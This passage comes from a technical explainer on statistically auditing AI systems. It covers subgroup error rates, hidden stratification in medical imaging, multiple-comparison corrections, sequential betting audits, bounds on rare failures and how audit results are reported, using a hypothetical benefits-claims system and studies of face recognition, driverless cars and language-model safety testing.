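p is the average error rate and s is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups. If the average is 2% and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, K is 48. Suppose the auditor has 16 claims from students and finds 2 errors, or 12.5%. The weight is 16 ÷ 64, or a quarter, so the pooled estimate is 4.6%. If the software had made no errors on the 16 claims, the estimate would have been 1.5%, which is more believable than zero.

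With 16 claims, a group's observed error rate is typically off from its true rate by 3.5 percentage points. The pooled estimate is typically off by 1.7 points if the assumptions about the average and the spread are right. Using no data from the group itself and simply assuming the 2% average would typically give an estimate that is off by 2.0 points. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the other groups' data, and the group's own 16 claims add little.

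Pooling can also hide a group with a high error rate, which is the kind the auditor most needs to find. The table shows the average pooled estimate for a group whose true error rate is 15%, using the same K.

| Claims from the group | Weight on the group's own rate | Average pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 3.0% |
| 16 | 25% | 5.3% |
| 48 | 50% | 8.5% |
| 144 | 75% | 11.8% |
| 312 | 87% | 13.3% |

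A group with four claims and an error rate three times the limit would usually appear to be within the limit. The method assumes that a high rate in a small sample is probably due to chance, which is true for most groups but not for a real outlier.

More elaborate models predict a group's rate from its traits instead of using one average for everyone, but they can make the same mistake when traits combine in an unexpected way. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of Cognitec at threshold 0.75, the false positive rate was 1.6% for white men, 3.2% for white women and 6.2% for Black men. A model that assumed the rate doubles for women in every ethnic group would predict 12.4% for Black women, but their measured rate was 38.5%. The test included 60 Black women, enough data to correct the model's estimate. With only three or four, the estimate would depend mostly on the doubling assumption.

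An auditor can use pooled estimates to decide which groups to sample next. The exact interval from a group's own cases is safer for deciding whether that group meets the limit, even if the interval is too wide for the group to pass.

### Missing and inferred group labels

All these methods need to know who belongs to each group. The police volunteers stated their own ethnicity, but an agency's files may not record it, and some claimants will decline to give it. Suppose an audit includes 100 claims from people known to belong to a group, with 5 errors, and 50 claims from people who gave no answer, with 4 errors. The group's error rate in the audit could be anywhere between

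5 ÷ 146 = 3.4%

if the only members among the 50 are the 46 people with correct results, and

9 ÷ 104 = 8.7%

if the only members are the four people with errors. Leaving out the people who gave no answer gives 5%, but that is right only if members who answered and members who didn't have the same error rate. This range comes before any sampling error, and collecting more claims with the same share of missing answers would not narrow it.

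The auditor could instead guess the group from surnames or postcodes. Wrong guesses mix the groups together and usually make the difference between them look smaller. Suppose the software errs on 15% of the group's claims and 2% of the others. If 60% of the people whom the auditor labels as members really are members, and 4% of the rest are too, the measured rates are

labelled as members: 0.60 × 15% + 0.40 × 2% = 9.8%

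everyone else: 0.04 × 15% + 0.96 × 2% = 2.5%

The measured gap is 7.3 points, while the true gap is 13. Dividing 7.3 by 0.56 (0.60 − 0.04) recovers the true gap, but only if the software errs equally often on members who are labeled as members and those who are not. If the software makes more errors on the same unfamiliar surnames that the auditor uses to guess membership, the corrected gap will be too large. The auditor also has to ask a sample of people directly whether they are members to get the 60% and 4% figures.

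Police searches make the problem worse. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) calls on all forces to test routinely for bias, yet in a search for an unknown suspect, nobody can ask the person in the photograph which subgroup they belong to. Volunteers can supply these labels, but they and their pictures differ from the people and pictures in real searches.

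### Unequal error rates and unfair treatment

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that a difference in error rates between groups, even when measured precisely, does not by itself make a system unfair, and that equal rates would not make it fair. Even the best possible predictor generally performs differently across groups whose cases differ. An invented example with three groups of claimants illustrates both points.

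| Group | Errors on employed claims | Errors on self-employed claims | Share self-employed | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5% | 50% | 3.0% |
| B | 1% | 5% | 10% | 1.4% |
| C | 2.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 3.0% |

The software treats similar claims from groups A and B identically, but A's overall error rate is twice B's because more of its members are self-employed. Groups A and C have the same overall error rate, although the software is less accurate for C than for A on claims from self-employed members and on claims from other members.

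Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting a controlled comparison alongside the ordinary rates. The auditor reweights the whole population to match one group's mix of cases, then compares the resulting error rate with the group's own. If the mix explains why the group's rate differs from the population's, the two rates should match. In the example, a population with the error rates of groups A and B, reweighted to group C's mix, would have a rate of 1.4%. Comparing this with C's actual rate of 3.0% would reveal the problem.

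The right variable to control for depends on why the groups differ. Matching the inputs works for a covariate shift between groups, where similar cases have the same chance of each outcome regardless of group. Matching the true outcomes works for a prevalence shift, but only if the system does not use group membership as an input. Neither kind of matching is enough if similar cases have different outcomes in different groups.

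Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census data. Differences in the inputs explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. They generally didn't explain much of the gap when it predicted who had public health insurance, and adding each person's race or ethnicity as an input improved those predictions for nearly every group.

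In the live face recognition test, Corsight's software recognised Black men most often, at 94%. But more Black volunteers attended on the day in Piccadilly Circus when the overall recognition rate was highest, at 93%, compared with 84% on the worst day. The National Physical Laboratory says this contributed to the differences between groups. Comparing volunteers who walked past on the same day would remove that effect.

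A difference in error rates that the mix of claims explains can still be the developer's fault. If the software handles self-employed claims badly because the developer trained it on very few, matching the mix removes the gap between groups A and B, even though better training could reduce A's errors. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their comparison can't distinguish a poorly fitted model from cases that are hard for any model. Whatever the reason, people in group A receive more than twice as many wrong decisions as those in B, so the agency still needs each group's ordinary error rate.

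Both kinds of comparison also depend on unbiased data. If the auditor treats officers' past decisions as correct, software that copied every decision, including the unfair refusals, would have an error rate of zero in every group. No reweighting would reveal the unfairness.

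## Searching for subgroups nobody listed

An auditor can only compare subgroups that someone has thought of and recorded. The benefits software might do badly on payslips photographed at an angle, or on claimants who state their income by the week instead of the month, and the agency's database would have no field identifying those claims. The same problem arises in medicine. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* notes that the subgroup analyses companies submit to the regulator generally require knowing the important groups beforehand. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that failures don't always follow the traits developers have on record.

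### Hidden stratification

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known example of hidden stratification, where an average conceals failures in a subgroup. The researchers tested an AI model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then recorded which collapsed lungs in the test set had drains.

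The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The model was much worse at finding the untreated cases, which can be fatal.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for such groups. Experts can list the kinds of case in advance and label each one, but they may leave out an important kind. A reviewer can search the system's errors for patterns, as the radiologist did, but may not recognise a pattern or may never see a rare one. A clustering algorithm can group similar cases automatically, but it finds only groups that look different in the data it uses. Among the collapsed-lung cases, a simple algorithm produced one cluster with many errors and another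 with few. Drains were present in 17% of cases in the first cluster and 84% in the second. On X-rays of limbs, the algorithm barely separated the groups that a radiologist had already identified.

In *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, Oakden-Rayner (2021) tested an AI system for hip fractures on 400 X-rays. Comparing results by age, sex and type of fracture revealed nothing unusual. Oakden-Rayner then read through the errors and identified a group of six X-rays of abnormal bones. The system was wrong on three of them, or 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. The exact 95% interval for 3 errors in 6 cases runs from 12% to 88%, and even this overstates what six cases can establish, because Oakden-Rayner defined the group after seeing that it contained errors.

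In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used a clustering method that groups images by their appearance and the tested model's answers. They defined 15 groups using one set of images and measured the model's accuracy in each group on another set. For a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, accuracy was around 90% in most groups but below 60% in some. Groups based on recorded traits such as age, sex and other illnesses showed no gap that large.

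Such a group can be hard to interpret. In a test on skin lesions, the model was only 5% accurate on one group of 721 harmless and 17 malignant lesions, so it must have called nearly all the harmless ones malignant. The method used the model's answers to form the group, so it may simply have collected false alarms. Someone would have to look at the images to see whether they share anything else.

Some systems still perform well when researchers look for hidden groups. Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, tested a commercial system that checks the position of tubes and catheters on chest X-rays. It performed similarly on most types of device but worse on one, a thin catheter inserted through the arm. Some of the researchers worked for the developer. The team chose the device types beforehand, so the result doesn't rule out worse performance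 on groups they hadn't considered.

They also noticed that all ten badly placed breathing tubes the system missed were in patients with another device in the gullet or stomach. That suggests a hidden subgroup only if such devices were less common among the badly placed tubes the system caught. An auditor who looks only at the errors can easily mistake a feature common to both groups for a cause of the errors.

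### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Listing more traits soon produces more groups than any audit can test. Ten yes-or-no traits, such as whether the claimant is self-employed, divide claims into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells. With 400 claims, at least 624 cells would be empty. If a group can also be defined by only some of the traits, as "self-employed women of any age" is, each trait has three settings (yes, no or either) and there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible groups, including the one that contains every claim.

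Searching many groups for the highest error rate also creates selection bias. Suppose the software errs on exactly 2% of every kind of claim, and the auditor divides the 400 claims into 20 groups of 20. By chance, some groups will have more errors than others. The worst group's observed error rate will be about 9% on average, and in 71% of such audits it will be at least 10%. An auditor who reported the worst group's rate as a fault in the software would be wrong, because the difference between groups is due to chance.

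An ordinary test on the worst group alone does not account for the auditor having picked it from 20 groups. If the true error rate is 2% in every group, the chance of 3 or more errors in a given group's 20 claims is only 0.7%, so 3 errors would look like strong evidence of a problem. But the chance that at least one of the 20 groups has 3 or more errors is 13%.

The simplest remedy is to test the suspected group on fresh claims. If its high error rate was only due to chance, its rate on the new claims will be 2% on average. The auditor can hold back part of the original sample for this test, but with 400 claims there would be very few from any one group. Drawing new claims from that group, as in a stratified audit, works better if the files make those claims easy to find.

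Another remedy is to divide the allowed false alarm rate among the groups, as with several listed groups. If the total rate is 5%, each of the 20 groups would need at least 4 errors in 20 claims to raise an alarm. A group with a true error rate of 15% would produce that many only about 35% of the time.

The auditor can also compute simultaneous bounds, which are wide enough to hold for every group at once, and may then pick out any group after seeing the results. For a single group chosen in advance with no errors in 20 claims, the 97.5% upper bound on the error rate is 17%. If the bounds must hold for all 20 groups together, the simple method of dividing the 2.5% evenly among them raises this to 28%.

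### Flagging and certifying many groups

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2024) offers less wasteful versions of both corrections. One flags groups where the system does badly, and the other gives bounds that can certify groups where it does well enough. Both need only the system's results on cases the developer did not use for training.

To flag groups, the auditor first chooses a tolerance, such as an error rate 5 percentage points above average. Each group then gets a p-value, the chance of a result at least this bad if the group were within the tolerance. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

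kth smallest p-value ≤ k × 10% ÷ number of groups

The auditor flags the groups with the k smallest p-values. With 20 groups, flagging one requires the smallest p-value to be 0.5% or less, but flagging two only requires the second smallest to be 1% or less, and flagging three requires the third smallest to be 1.5% or less. This rule, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of flags that are wrong. Here that average is at most 10%, so an auditor should still expect some false flags in a long list.

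Cherian and Candès accept this weaker guarantee for flags because wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying one. They prove it for large samples, assuming that the auditor knows the comparison rate in advance and that either the groups don't overlap or the outcome is yes-or-no. The estimated error rates of the flagged groups are still exaggerated, because the auditor uses the same data to select the groups and to estimate their error rates.

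To calculate the bounds, a computer redraws the test cases hundreds of times. Each time, it takes the difference between each group's rate in the redrawn data and its original rate, scales it for group size, and records the largest result. The 95th percentile of these largest differences sets the margin for every group. Unlike dividing the error allowance among the groups, this method makes use of the fact that overlapping groups tend to have high or low rates together.

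In large samples, all the bounds hold at once 95% of the time. The guarantee is weaker for a small audit. In simulations with 200 cases, bounds meant to all hold at once 90% of the time did so only 81% to 87% of the time. The method is also a form of the bootstrap, so it is unreliable for the benefits audit, where many groups would have no errors.

Cherian and Candès applied the flagging method to COMPAS, a program used in American courts to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Earlier work had found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Cherian and Candès used records on 6,781 people to search dozens of combinations of race, sex and age for false positive rates at least 5 percentage points above average. The method flagged younger Black defendants, but also nearly every other group of defendants under 25, so comparing by race alone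 had missed part of the pattern.

The flagging method needs a list of groups, though the list can be long. To look for unlisted groups, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the data into two parts. An algorithm such as a decision tree proposes groups using the first part, and the auditor tests them on the second. The algorithm can only build groups from information in the files.

### Testing whether any bad group exists

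Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, ask the easier question of whether any poorly calibrated group exists. A risk model is calibrated for a group if its average predicted probability matches how often the event happens in that group. A hospital model that gives a group of patients a 20% risk of readmission is poorly calibrated for them if 35% are readmitted.

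The auditor splits the data in two and uses the first part to train several models that predict where the system's probabilities are too low. These models rank the cases in the second part, with the most suspicious first. Going down the list, the auditor keeps a running total of how far the actual events exceed the predicted ones, giving more weight to the more suspicious cases. A high peak in this total near the start suggests that the system's probabilities are much too low for a small group.

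The benefits auditor could adapt this by treating the 5% limit as the predicted chance of an error on every claim. Suppose the second part has 1,000 claims, and the software makes 25 errors on the 100 most suspicious claims and 18 on the other 900. The overall error rate is 4.3%, which is within the limit. But at a 5% error rate, the 100 most suspicious claims would be expected to produce only 5 errors, so the running total (ignoring the weights) reaches 20 before it falls. The auditor compares this peak with the peaks in simulations where every claim has a 5% chance of error. Fewer than one simulation in 100 would peak that high.

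With a single split, the test's false alarm rate stays within the chosen level for any sample size, even if the models that rank the cases are useless. Poor models only make the test more likely to miss a real problem. A version that reuses the data through cross-validation detects more real problems, but its guarantee is approximate and applies to large samples.

A positive result shows that the system performs poorly for some group, but not exactly who is in it. Feng and colleagues suggest checking which traits matter most to the result. For a readmission model at a San Francisco hospital, these were the predicted risk itself, followed by how often the patient had been in contact with the hospital. A negative result doesn't prove that the system works for everyone. The 400-claim audit would be too small to learn much, because the ranking models would have only half of its 8 errors to learn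 from.

### Betting against the system

Auditors often test a few cases, look at the failures, and choose the next cases accordingly. They may also stop whenever they think they have seen enough. This invalidates ordinary significance tests. For example, an auditor who checks an ordinary p-value after every case and never stops will eventually get a "significant" result even if nothing is wrong.

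*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) makes this way of working statistically valid by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1. Before each case, the auditor chooses a suspected group and bets that the system does worse on it than the target allows. The auditor then draws a case from that group at random.

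For the benefits software, the auditor might bet that a group's error rate is 15% instead of 5%. An error then multiplies the money by 0.15 ÷ 0.05 = 3, and a correct result multiplies it by 0.85 ÷ 0.95 = 0.895. If the group's true error rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1

so the game is fair. If the true rate is lower, the auditor loses money on average. A large profit is therefore evidence that the software breaches the limit somewhere.

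| Errors in 20 claims | Money after starting with £1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | £0.36 |
| 3 | £4.08 |
| 4 | £13.66 |
| 5 | £45.82 |

To keep the false alarm rate at or below α, the auditor declares a failure only when the initial £1 has grown to £1/α, which is £40 at the agency's 2.5% level. The chance of ever turning £1 into £40 in a fair game is at most 1 in 40. Otherwise a player who stopped at £40 would make a profit on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. This limit holds whichever groups the auditor bets on and whenever the auditor stops. Five errors in 20 claims would be enough to declare a failure, and an auditor who had found only four could continue checking claims.

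Zhou and colleagues test two hypotheses. The model's hypothesis is that every group above a minimum size (5% of cases in their experiments) meets the target. The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's search will have settled on a failing group after a set number of cases. The auditor bets against the model's hypothesis, and winning enough money shows that the system has failed. After the set number of cases, the auditor also starts betting against the auditor's own hypothesis, and winning enough money on those bets means that the system has passed this audit. The two hypotheses can't both be true, so testing them together doesn't raise the chance of a false conclusion. The audit can also end without either result.

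In simulations with science questions, an auditor who knew which group was failing could prove it with 15 to 25 observations. But the simulated failures were often severe, and some models answered only 25% to 40% of the chemistry questions correctly against a target of 85%. If the benefits software erred on 15% of a group's claims, an auditor using the bets above would need more than 50 claims on average, even if they chose the right group from the start.

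An auditor who has to find the group first will lose money on early bets. The most successful version in the experiments therefore adjusts the size of the suspected failure as results come in, and spreads the stake over many possible starting points so that a slow start doesn't use it up. Zhou and colleagues tried it on a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the type of fact. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weaker types without being given their accuracy rates, though the text it learned from included a definition of each type.

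An audit takes longer to pass a system than to fail it. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance at declaring a pass before the budget runs out, because a search that has found nothing might still find something on its next attempt. Passing the benefits software by betting on a 2% error rate against the 5% limit would take about 300 further claims if its true error rate were 2%.

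A pass shows that the system is robust only if the auditor would have found a failing group if one existed, and the proof of this assumes an unlimited budget. An auditor who bets only on groups defined by age and sex could pass software that misreads most foreign payslips. In the simulations, auditors who followed fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a failing group.

An audit of this kind also can't estimate an average error rate, because the auditor keeps choosing claims that the system seems likely to get wrong. The share of errors among those claims may not describe any particular group either, since the bets can move from one group to another. The agency still needs its 400 random claims to check the 5% limit, and a fresh random sample from any failing group to estimate that group's error rate.

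## Errors too rare to appear in the test

Some errors are serious even if they are too rare to affect whether the software meets a 5% limit. Suppose the benefits software sometimes confuses two people with the same name and date of birth, and stops the wrong person's payments. If this happens once in 100,000 claims, an audit of 400 claims has a 99.6% chance of missing it.

### The rule of three

If an error has probability p on each claim, the chance of seeing none in n independent claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

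(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. With 400 error-free claims, the bound is 0.75%, or one in 133. (The exact bound given earlier was 0.9% because the agency uses a 97.5% confidence level, which replaces the 3 with 3.7.) To show that an error occurs less than once in a million claims, the auditor would need 3 million claims without that error. Officers would spend a million hours marking them, and an agency that receives 50,000 claims a year would take 60 years to collect them. If the error occurred once, the auditor would need 4.7 million claims.

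The same arithmetic applies to replayed conversations. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 = 9.5%

Even if OpenAI had replayed all of its 1.3 million conversations through one model, it would have had only a 12% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The failure would soon turn up in real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries a day, and a billion queries would include about 100 such failures.

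### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

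In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, from the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long NASA would have to test a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

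Testing faster than real time helps with some systems. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the 1.14 million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it this way saves no time. The benefits software is more like the system with one input a day, but an officer also needs 20 minutes to decide whether each answer is right.

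Fixing errors as they appear doesn't solve the problem either. The most frequent faults tend to show up first, so each repair improves the system less than the one before. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also say that an observer who knows only that a system has run for some time without failing should give even odds that it will run that long again before it fails. The observer would therefore have to watch a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds of a billion more.

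Fatal car crashes are so rare that measuring their rate in a road test would take impractically long. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, and the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, for about 400 years, to collect it.

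Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now covered nearly the first of these distances. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. The exact 95% interval for a count of three ends at about nine, so chance can't explain the difference. An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

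The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's figure. A single death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles. Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, so the national death rate may be the wrong comparison.

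Nearly all of these 271 million miles came after deployment, with passengers in the cars and other people on the roads. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles, too few to compare its injury or death rate with that of human drivers. The 271 million miles probably also cover many versions of the software, in which case no single version has driven all of them.

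### Oversampling risky cases

An auditor who knows where a rare error is likely to occur can test more of those cases and correct for the oversampling with importance weights, as in the adjustment for a new population. Suppose 1% of claimants share a name and date of birth with someone else on file. The auditor takes 3,000 of their claims from the archive, along with 1,000 other claims, and finds that the software mixed up two people in 3 of them.

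| | Shared name and birth date | All other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real claims | 1% | 99% |
| Claims tested | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Weight of each claim | 0.013 | 3.96 |
| Mix-ups found | 3 | 0 |
| 95% upper bound on the group's own rate | 0.26% | 0.30% |
| That bound multiplied by the group's share | 2.6 in 100,000 | 297 in 100,000 |

The estimated rate for all claims is

1% × 3/3,000 + 99% × 0/1,000 = 1 in 100,000

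If that is the true rate, a random sample of 4,000 claims would have a 96% chance of containing no mix-ups, so an ordinary audit would almost certainly have missed what the oversampling found.

But the last row of the table shows that the 1,000 other claims can't rule out a rate of 297 in 100,000, which is worse than the bound of 75 in 100,000 that 4,000 random claims with no mix-ups would give. One mix-up among the 1,000 would raise the estimate from 1 to 100 in 100,000.

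To claim a very low overall rate, the auditor has to assume that the error almost never happens outside the risky group. With conventional software, a programmer might confirm this by reading the code that matches records, but there may be no such code if a language model does the matching.

### Running the same prompt many times

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a clean result on one run doesn't show that the prompt is safe. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 2% of the time, there is a 94% chance that three runs will all be clean and a 13% chance that a hundred will.

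Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran 90 prompts from a safety benchmark through four models, first 3 times each and then 100 times. The temperature, which controls how random the answers are, was zero both times. For every model, fewer prompts had no failures after 100 runs than after 3. Some decline was expected, since each prompt had many more chances to fail, but the decline still matters for a product because thousands of users may send much the same prompt.

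The gap between models depended heavily on what counted as a failure. Gemma 3N gave harmful answers about 4 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B. The ratio rose to 11 when Broadwater also counted answers that should have been refusals, and fell to 2.5 when gibberish counted too.

As with benefit claims, running the same prompts repeatedly gives a less precise overall rate than running the same number of new prompts. But repeated runs let an auditor estimate how likely each prompt is to cause a failure and use those probabilities to make a forecast.

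### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues call a prompt's chance of producing a given failure its elicitation probability. In a test of 1,000 prompts, even the riskiest prompt may have such a low elicitation probability that no failure occurs. A deployment with a hundred times as many prompts will probably include some riskier ones, and their method forecasts how much riskier those prompts will be.

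It converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assumes that among the riskiest prompts the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. So each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks toward zero by the same factor. In this invented example, the test covers 1,000 prompts and the last two rows are forecasts.

| Number of prompts | Chance of failure on one run of the riskiest prompt |
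|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 |

The probability rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, so the exponent shrinks by a sixth. Shrinking it by a sixth twice more gives 10⁻⁴·¹⁷ and then 10⁻³·⁴⁷. Jones and colleagues fit their line to the ten highest scores in the test instead of two.

They tried this on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To measure very small probabilities with little compute, they mostly calculated how likely the model was to write one particular harmful sentence. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

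The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 50-fold, so some of the other forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of about 250-fold and underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

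Forecasts were much more accurate in a smaller test in which Jones and colleagues ran each prompt 100 to 500 times and counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. They were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. But a few hundred runs can measure only fairly large probabilities, so this test is weaker evidence about extremely rare failures.

The forecast assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as the prompts in use, which is false if attackers change their methods after release. It also assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data. A failure with an unusual trigger that none of the test prompts resembles might not affect the ten highest scores. The experiments also covered deployments only up to 1,000 times larger than the test, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase.

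### Using evidence about how the system was built

An auditor may have reasons to trust a system before testing it, such as the developer's record or the way the developer built it. A Bayesian argument combines that trust with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that a system will run for another t hours, after t₀ hours without failure, as

((b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

where a and b describe what the observer believed beforehand. If a is 1, then b is the number of hours that the observer would have given even odds of before any testing. Suppose the observer tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million more. Then b has to be 999,000. The observer must already have believed nearly everything that the test was supposed to show.

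A developer's record rarely justifies such a strong belief. If all n earlier products met the requirement, and the observer has no other information, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). For ten successes, that is 92%. Even this figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. The problem may be worse for an AI developer whose latest model differs from the last in size, training data and training method. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a software standard that omits guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods did not justify confidence.

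A conservative Bayesian argument needs less prior information. Suppose the limit is one failure in a million cases, and the auditor can defend only one belief, that there is a 90% chance that the true rate is 1 in 10 million or lower. The most pessimistic version of this belief puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 10 million and the other 10% just above the limit. A million clean cases would have a probability of 0.905 at the lower rate and 0.368 at the higher one, so the auditor's confidence that the system meets the limit becomes

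(0.9 × 0.905) ÷ (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) = 95.7%

About 830,000 clean cases would be enough to reach 95%, compared with 3 million under the rule of three. The difference comes entirely from the auditor's prior belief. An auditor who started at 50% instead of 90% would need about 3.3 million clean cases. Testing only 400 cases would leave an auditor who started at 90% still at 90%.

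## Reporting the estimate to those who decide

A minister or a hospital board usually sees only the audit report, and sometimes only its headline. A headline of "98% accurate" could describe 1 error in 50 cases or 800 errors in 40,000. The exact interval for the error rate extends up to 10.6% with 50 cases, but only up to 2.1% with 40,000. The headline also omits which cases the auditor tested and what counted as an error.

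The benefits software made 8 errors on 400 of last year's claims, so its developer could truthfully advertise it as 98% accurate. But only 50 of those claims came from self-employed people, and the agency expects them to file a quarter of next year's claims. Suppose the auditor therefore runs a three-month silent trial and draws 400 of the new claims at random. Of these, 100 come from self-employed people, and the software makes 13 errors across all 400.

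### A full statement

| Part of the report | Entry for the benefits software |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4.2 gives a wrong result, or none, on fewer than 5% of new claims when a quarter come from self-employed people |
| Sampling | Random sample of 400 from the 12,500 claims that arrived in three months, one per claimant |
| Errors | 13 in 400 (3.25%): 9 ineligible claims passed, 3 eligible claims refused, 1 left undecided |
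| Sampling interval | 1.7% to 5.5% (exact, 95%) |
| Marking | Two officers marked every claim separately and disagreed on 5. A senior officer counted 2 of the 5 as errors |
| Range of shift | Estimate of 2.8% to 4.2% if the self-employed share is between 20% and 35% |
| People in employment | 3 errors in 300 (interval 0.2% to 2.9%) |
| Self-employed people | 10 errors in 100 (interval 4.9% to 17.6%) |
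| Claims with foreign documents | 0 errors in 4 (upper bound 60%) |
| Not tested | Appeals, officers' use of the results, claims under new rules, errors too rare to appear in 400 claims |
| Earlier audits | One, on last year's claims: 8 errors in 400 |
| Expiry | After 50,000 claims, or when the software or the rules change |
| Result | Inconclusive: the upper bound of 5.5% is above the 5% limit |

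The marking entry matters because the senior officer's decision on the five disputed claims determined whether the software passed. The total would have been 11, a pass, if the officer had counted none of them as errors, and 16 if the officer had counted all five. The decision stands because the agency and the auditor agreed on that procedure beforehand, but the agency should know that the result depended on two claims.

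The report should include earlier audits because a developer can repeat the audit until the software passes. Software with a true error rate of 5% has a 1.9% chance of passing one audit of 400 claims. If the developer commissioned ten separate audits, the chance of at least one pass would be about 17%, and a buyer who saw only the passing audit would be misled.

The result is "inconclusive" because the audit did not show that the software breaches the limit either. With 400 claims, the whole interval lies above 5% only if there are 30 or more errors. A count from 12 to 29 does not establish whether the error rate is above or below 5%. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which sets out an audit protocol for AI research agents, uses four verdicts for this reason: pass, refuted, inconclusive and not evaluated. It also requires an inconclusive verdict to be reported with its cause,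 either statistical uncertainty or an incomplete audit. The agency would need to test more claims in the first case and finish marking the existing ones in the second.

An expiry date can also have legal force. deVadoss argues that if regulation required such a record, using a system after that date without a new audit would breach a duty recorded in the deployer's own filing. Under the American doctrine of negligence per se, a court could then treat the breach itself as negligence, without asking whether the deployer had behaved reasonably.

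### Keeping sampling error and shift apart

The report gives two ranges for the overall error rate, 1.7% to 5.5% and 2.8% to 4.2%. The wider range reflects chance in the auditor's random draw of 400 claims. The narrower one reflects the agency's uncertainty about who will apply, and assumes that the software errs on 1% of employed people's claims and 10% of self-employed people's.

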